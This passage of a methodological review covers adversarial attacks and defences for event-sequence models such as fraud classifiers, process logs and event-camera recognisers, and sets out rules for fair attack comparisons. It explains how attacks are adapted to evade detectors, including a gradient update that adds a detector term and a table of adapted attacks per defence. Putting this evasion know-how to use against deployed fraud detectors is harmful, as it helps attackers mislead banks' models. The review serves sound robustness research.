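The simulated attacks clearly helped. The paper's headline average drop of 0.713% matches only the Wikipedia results, and the average drop on Yelp is about 2.4%. ROBAD had the highest score throughout, but its score did not always drop the least. Against LLaMA on Yelp it fell by 0.026, while the score of a rival defence based on fine-tuning fell by at most 0.013.

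All these scores are low. Half the Wikipedia users are vandals, so a rule that flags everyone catches every vandal and is correct for half the users it flags. Its F1 is 0.667, and no attack can change its output. ROBAD's F1 of 0.695 under attack is only slightly better, and all five rival models fell below 0.667 under both attacks.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

A fixed attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, because it targets the old model's weaknesses or does not account for the new detector. In the competition, for example, the best defended model scored 0.72 against the organisers' known attack, better than the undefended model on clean data. Zaytsev and colleagues report that once participants attacked one another's models, the defended models scored close to the baselines.

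*FraudBench* found many more successful attacks by enforcing validity rules during the search than by running an ordinary attack and then discarding the invalid results. On one dataset, the first method produced 2,832 successes and the second an average of 3.7.

For detectors, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, built the adaptation into the gradient step. They worked on continuous time series, where the attacker can repeat

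x ← x + ε · sign ∇ₓ [ J(f(x), y) − α log D(x) ]

J is the target model's loss, D(x) is the detector's probability that x comes from an attack, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The detector was trained on progressively weaker attacks, with the strength cut by 20% each time until the detector's accuracy fell below 90%.

Both measures in the table are one minus an F1 score, averaged over six datasets and four types of model.

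| Attack | Target model's error | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Adds the detector's loss | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Combines the losses by harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Adding the detector to the attack made it slightly less damaging but very hard to detect. Sokerin and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's gradients, kept the detector fixed and reported the best settings for each attack, all of which favoured the attacker. Adding the detector worked poorly for SimBA, which doesn't use gradients.

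The defences for event sequences need similar tests:

| Defence | A suitable adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Retraining on HotFlip's examples | Run HotFlip again with the retrained model's gradients |
| Detecting appended payments | Sample many endings and keep only those that pass the detector |
| Filtering single payments | Remove flagged payments from the list of candidates |
| Keeping critical behaviour units | Insert complete units that are common in harmless programs |
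| ROBAD | Train PETGEN against the finished ROBAD model |

The second of these could take little effort for an attacker who has a copy of the detector and can test endings privately. However, an ending that passes the detector also has to mislead the bank's model.

Adversarial training can still be worthwhile. It was the strongest defence that *FraudBench* evaluated, while a simple check for extreme values was unreliable. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tested adversarial training on graphs instead of sequences. It scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare crimes. An attack with a 10% budget lowered an undefended model's score from 99% to 80%, while adversarially trained models still scored about 88%. Training against an attack with a budget of only 0.5% gave most of that benefit.

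## What makes a comparison of attacks fair

Ranking attacks only by the share of predictions they change can mislead, because one attack may alter far more of each sequence than another. In the payments study, Fursov and colleagues report two attacks on Age 1 that replace existing payments. Sampling changes 55% of predictions by replacing about 13 payments per client, while the gradient attack changes 51% by replacing fewer than two.

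### Equal budgets

Fursov and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks do better than sampling. When the attacks append payments, they have equal budgets only on the Scoring dataset, where both add six. The gradient attack changes about twice as many predictions as sampling there, which supports the conclusion. On the two age datasets, sampling changes more predictions by adding two payments one at a time than the gradient attack does by adding four.

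Chakraborty and colleagues tried to equalise the distances in their tests of PermTPP, the attack that reorders and re-times events, but could only keep them within 10% of each other because the borrowed attacks have no setting that controls distance. On Taobao with full access, PermTPP raises the time error by 0.377 and the best borrowed attack raises it by 0.336. If damage grows in proportion to distance, a 10% larger distance would explain most of that gap. It wouldn't explain the gap in mark accuracy, which PermTPP lowers by 34 percentage points and the best borrowed attack by 25.

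Running every attack at several strengths avoids the problem, because readers can then compare the curves at any distance. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) does this for non-sequential tabular data, testing five attacks at the same eight settings, from no change up to the full range of a feature.

Some attacks have no budget and instead look for the smallest change that works. Comparing their average distances can be misleading, because each average covers only the inputs on which that attack succeeded. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the HopSkipJump attack produced about four times as many adversarial examples as BoundaryAttack, but with a higher median distance. The higher median alone doesn't show that HopSkipJump is the worse attack. Suppose attack A misleads the model on 10 easy clients with one edit each. Attack B does the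 same and also succeeds on 30 harder clients with three edits each. B's median is three edits and A's is one, although B does at least as well on every client. Reporting the share of all clients that each attack misleads within one, two or three edits would show that B is at least as good at each limit.

The choice of distance can also determine which attack does best. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that re-time events in event-camera recordings. Its own attack, Null, moves events only within fixed time windows, so a system that counts the events in each window gets the same input. When those counts are required to stay the same, Null succeeds on 81% of DVS gesture recordings and four other attacks succeed on none. Without this requirement, several of the others have higher success rates. Dipu and colleagues applied the requirement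 after generating the attacks, which favours Null, the only one designed to meet it. They present the result as descriptive, not as a contest between the attacks.

More than one distance is useful for timed events. *Generating Adversarial Events* (2026) divides the average time shift by the length of the trace. Delaying Tom's Initial Review by five minutes gives 5/(4 × 56) = 0.022, and the same delay in a trace lasting 56 hours gives 0.0004. Delaying all four of Tom's events by 56 minutes gives 1, because the average shift equals the length of the trace, while the distance defined by Chakraborty and colleagues gives 0.

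When an attack targets only some inputs, the attack it is compared with should target about the same share. *INTARG* (2026), which attacks forecasts of power consumption only at selected moments, matches this share in its experiments and measures the error at the attacked moments. A selective attack might choose moments that are already hard to forecast, so the comparison also needs the error at those same moments without an attack.

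### The error has to rise

On Taobao, two attacks borrowed from image research lower the model's average time prediction error from 0.973 to about 0.72, but they make its mark predictions much worse.

An attack can make a model's time predictions more accurate because it minimises one likelihood that covers times and marks together. Suppose Tom's Credit Check comes after 21 minutes, and the model predicts 30 minutes and gives the right mark a probability of 0.8. With a constant event rate, the log-likelihood is −4.10 for the time and −0.22 for the mark, or −4.32 in total. An attack then changes the predicted time to 22 minutes and the right mark's probability to 0.1. This lowers the total to −4.05 − 2.30 = −6.35, which was its objective, but also cuts the time error from nine minutes to one.

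A fair comparison needs each output's score without an attack. To show which attack damages time predictions most, it should also include a run of each attack that targets only the times.

Subtracting the clean score can also change how large one attack's lead over another looks. Chakraborty and colleagues report that in the black-box setting on Taobao, the time error is 36.5% higher under PermTPP than under the best borrowed attack (1.383 against 1.013). But the error was already 0.973 before either attack, so PermTPP added 0.410 and the borrowed attack only 0.040, about a tenth as much.

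### A competent target

In the DILMA paper, Fursov and colleagues attack a model that predicts which of four age groups a client belongs to, and it is right for only 46% of clients. If many of its predictions are borderline, we can learn little from the results about which attack searches better.

*TabAttackBench* suggests that models below about 60% accuracy aren't worth attacking. That rule would exclude this model and the Age 1 GRU, which classifies 56% of clients correctly. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how hard the task is. It would admit the insurance-fraud model, whose 99% accuracy is barely higher than that of a model that never reports fraud. A better test is how much more accurate the model is than always predicting the most common class. Dipu and colleagues kept a target with only 13.55% accuracy but treated that result as supporting evidence, which seems reasonable.

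Counting only inputs that the model first classified correctly removes part of the problem. The success formula printed in *TabAttackBench* instead counts every attacked input that ends up with a wrong label, including those the model got wrong from the start. Logistic regression is right for 64% of cases in the benchmark's Higgs dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36%. The same attack would have a success rate of 3% against the neural network for breast cancer, which is right 97% of the time. The benchmark includes a budget of zero, so readers can at least see the success rate before any input is changed.

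### Random edits and plain reconstruction

An attack should do more damage than the same amount of random editing. Dipu and colleagues test this unusually strictly. For each altered recording, they take the exact time shifts that the attack used, forwards and backwards, and apply them to randomly chosen events. Any difference in success must then come from which events the attack chose. Against a GRU on DVS gesture, the Null attack succeeds on 98.7% of recordings and the random version on 2.2%. On another dataset, CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeds about as often, at 99.0%, but the random version succeeds on 22.0%, a difference between the datasets that the attack's success rates alone would not show.

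The random version also needs as many attempts as the attack. Otherwise an attack that can test 100 candidates on the target might seem better than random only because it gets more guesses. The DILMA paper uses SamplingFool as a baseline of this kind, though it draws plausible events instead of purely random ones. The payments study measures how closely random payments resemble ordinary ones, but not how many predictions they change. It also compares its attacks favourably with a brute-force greedy attack, but its results tables don't include that attack.

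In the business-process benchmark by Stevens and colleagues, seven of the eight attacks may be random edits. According to one passage, the model's output guides the black-box attacks, but in the printed algorithm only the gradient attack uses the model. The other seven generate candidates and keep the one whose autoencoder code is closest to the original's, and the classifier makes its prediction only afterwards. If the software follows the algorithm, these seven measure sensitivity to noise, and the three that replace activities directly can serve as controls for the gradient attack.

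| Event logs | Three random replacements | Replacing every activity | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 12% (3 edits) | 41% (29 edits) | 53% (16 edits) |
| Building permits | 6% (3 edits) | 38% (26 edits) | 4% (6.5 edits) |

On the loan data, the gradient attack beats random replacement of every activity while making about half as many edits. On the building permit data, it does no better than three random replacements. The comparison is rough because the gradient attack ran only against the LSTM, while the other results cover four kinds of model.

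Attacks that rebuild a sequence need a second control that rebuilds it without attacking. For the business-process autoencoder, this control encodes and decodes each trace unedited. For DILMA, it takes the language model's most probable output before any adjustment. If that output already differs from the original, some of DILMA's edits do not come from its search. For PermTPP, a researcher could softly reorder each sequence using random scores to measure how much damage blending events does by itself.

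### How much the substitute has in common with the target

Papers use "black-box" for attacks of very different difficulty. The table shows what the attacker's substitute shares with the target in several studies.

| Substitute | Example |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and training data, new random seed | PermTPP |
| Same architecture, different clients | Payments study, GRU attacked through a GRU |
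| Different architecture, half of the target's training data | DILMA |
| Different architecture, different clients | Payments study, LSTM attacked through a CNN |
| Different architecture and different input features | Credit-default competition, GRU and gradient boosting |

Two models trained on the same clients with different seeds differ in little more than their starting weights and the order of their training examples, so they still learn the same accidental patterns. If five of the six training clients who used a certain shop happened to default, both models may associate that shop with default, and an attack on one will probably work on the other. A substitute trained on different clients wouldn't learn this pattern.

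Giving the substitute a different architecture from the target further reduces the overlap between them. DILMA's substitute processes events with filters three and five events wide, so it can't easily learn that one event matters only because of another twenty places earlier. A recurrent target can learn this dependence, and the substitute's gradient then doesn't reflect it.

In the payments study, the substitute and the target's architecture both change, so the results can't isolate the effect of the substitute. Measuring that effect requires attacking the same target through several substitutes.

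Tuning can also give an attack access that its description leaves out. DILMA generates its sequences using only the substitute, but Fursov and colleagues chose its settings by trying all 11,000 combinations in a grid and keeping the one with the best normalised accuracy drop, a score that depends on the target's predictions. An attacker without those predictions couldn't tune DILMA this way. The tuning also favours DILMA over HotFlip, which has no settings to tune. DILMA's language model was also trained on all the available data, while its substitute classifier was trained on only half.

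### Scoring a sequence that could be in the log

A fair comparison runs the target model on the sequence the attacker would submit. After the search, a researcher can write the altered events to an ordinary log, sort them by time, and recompute anything derived from them, such as the gap since the previous event. The edit count, validity check and prediction should all use this log. Dipu and colleagues do the equivalent for an attack that searches over fractions of events, by converting its result to whole events before scoring it.

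Skipping the validity check can inflate an attack's success rate. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, HopSkipJump without constraints spread records almost evenly across the values of a categorical field, with about 800 for each value, unlike the original data. Adding constraints kept the field realistic and took little extra time.

A model may also make several predictions from one record. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tests a model that reads a signal from particle accelerator equipment through a sliding window. Its attack therefore makes one change to the signal and optimises it over all the affected windows. Prefixes of a business process also overlap. An attack on Tom's first three events might replace his Initial Review, while a separate attack on all four leaves it in place. Each could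 succeed, but no single log could contain both. If the bank makes a prediction after every step, the attacker has to choose one version of the events for all the predictions.

### Effort and repetition

Attacks with equal budgets can still use different amounts of computation. In *TabAttackBench*, the fast gradient sign method takes one step, two iterative attacks take ten, DeepFool takes up to 50, and the Carlini-Wagner attack takes up to 100, spread over ten short runs.

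Dipu and colleagues compare two attacks, Null and C-PGD, allowing both the same moves and three gradient evaluations each on DVS gesture. Null is a greedy search that scores moves much as HotFlip scores replacements, by comparing gradients at the old and new times. C-PGD relaxes the event counts to fractions and rounds them at the end. C-PGD succeeds on 84.5% of recordings and Null on 81.6%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. More steps improve C-PGD further. This is a cleaner comparison of a relaxation with a greedy search than any in the main studies of event logs and payments, though it covers one kind of data and one target network.

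Which attack takes less time also depends on how many sequences the attacker wants to alter. Suppose a trained attack like PermTPP needs ten hours of training and then a hundredth of a second per sequence, while a search needs no training but ten seconds per sequence. The trained attack takes less time overall if the attacker alters more than about 3,600 sequences. A useful report would give training time and time per sequence separately, along with the number of queries to the target and the number of labelled records the attacker needs.

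Repeated runs can show whether one attack's small lead over another is more than chance, but only if the researcher counts independent cases. The business-process benchmark includes many prefixes from each trace, and a trace that is easy to attack after 20 events is probably easy after 21. If there are 40 prefixes from each of 100 traces, and outcomes within a trace have a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 results carry about as much information as 4,000/(1 + 39 × 0.5) = 195 independent ones. Dipu and colleagues handle a similar problem by resampling whole recordings when they compute confidence intervals.

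### A minimal protocol

*TabAttackBench* lists earlier attack benchmarks for images, graphs, questions about images and time series, but none for event sequences. *FraudBench* covers part of the gap for financial data. A researcher comparing attacks on event sequences could start with these rules:

1. Give every attack the same budget and operations, and report results at several budgets.
2. Report the clean score for each output, next to that of a simple rule.
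3. Count successes only among inputs that the model first got right.
4. Run random edits with the same budget and number of attempts.
5. If the attack rebuilds sequences, also rebuild them without attacking.
6. Score real, valid sequences.
7. State what the substitute shares with the target, and test at least one different architecture.
8. Report queries, computing time and the variation between runs.

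The table applies these rules to four of the main studies.

| Rule | DILMA | Payments | Business processes | PermTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | No | For some appended payments | No, 1 to 31 edits | Within 10% |
| Clean scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for times and marks |
| Only inputs first classified correctly | No | No | Yes | No, averages over all events |
| Random edits | Partly, through SamplingFool | Only for plausibility | Yes, if the printed algorithm is right | No |
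| Plain reconstruction | No | Not needed for appended payments | No | No |
| Real sequences | Yes, validity unchecked | Yes | Real activities, validity unchecked | Unclear |
| Different architecture | Yes | Yes | Seven attacks need no substitute | No |
| Cost and variation | Settings only | Settings, and repeated runs for one defence | Variation across logs | Claims lower inference times, but gives no timings or variation |

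Researchers can follow the rules about counting and controls using existing attacks. All four teams have published their code, so others could add random edits and plain reconstruction to the existing experiments.
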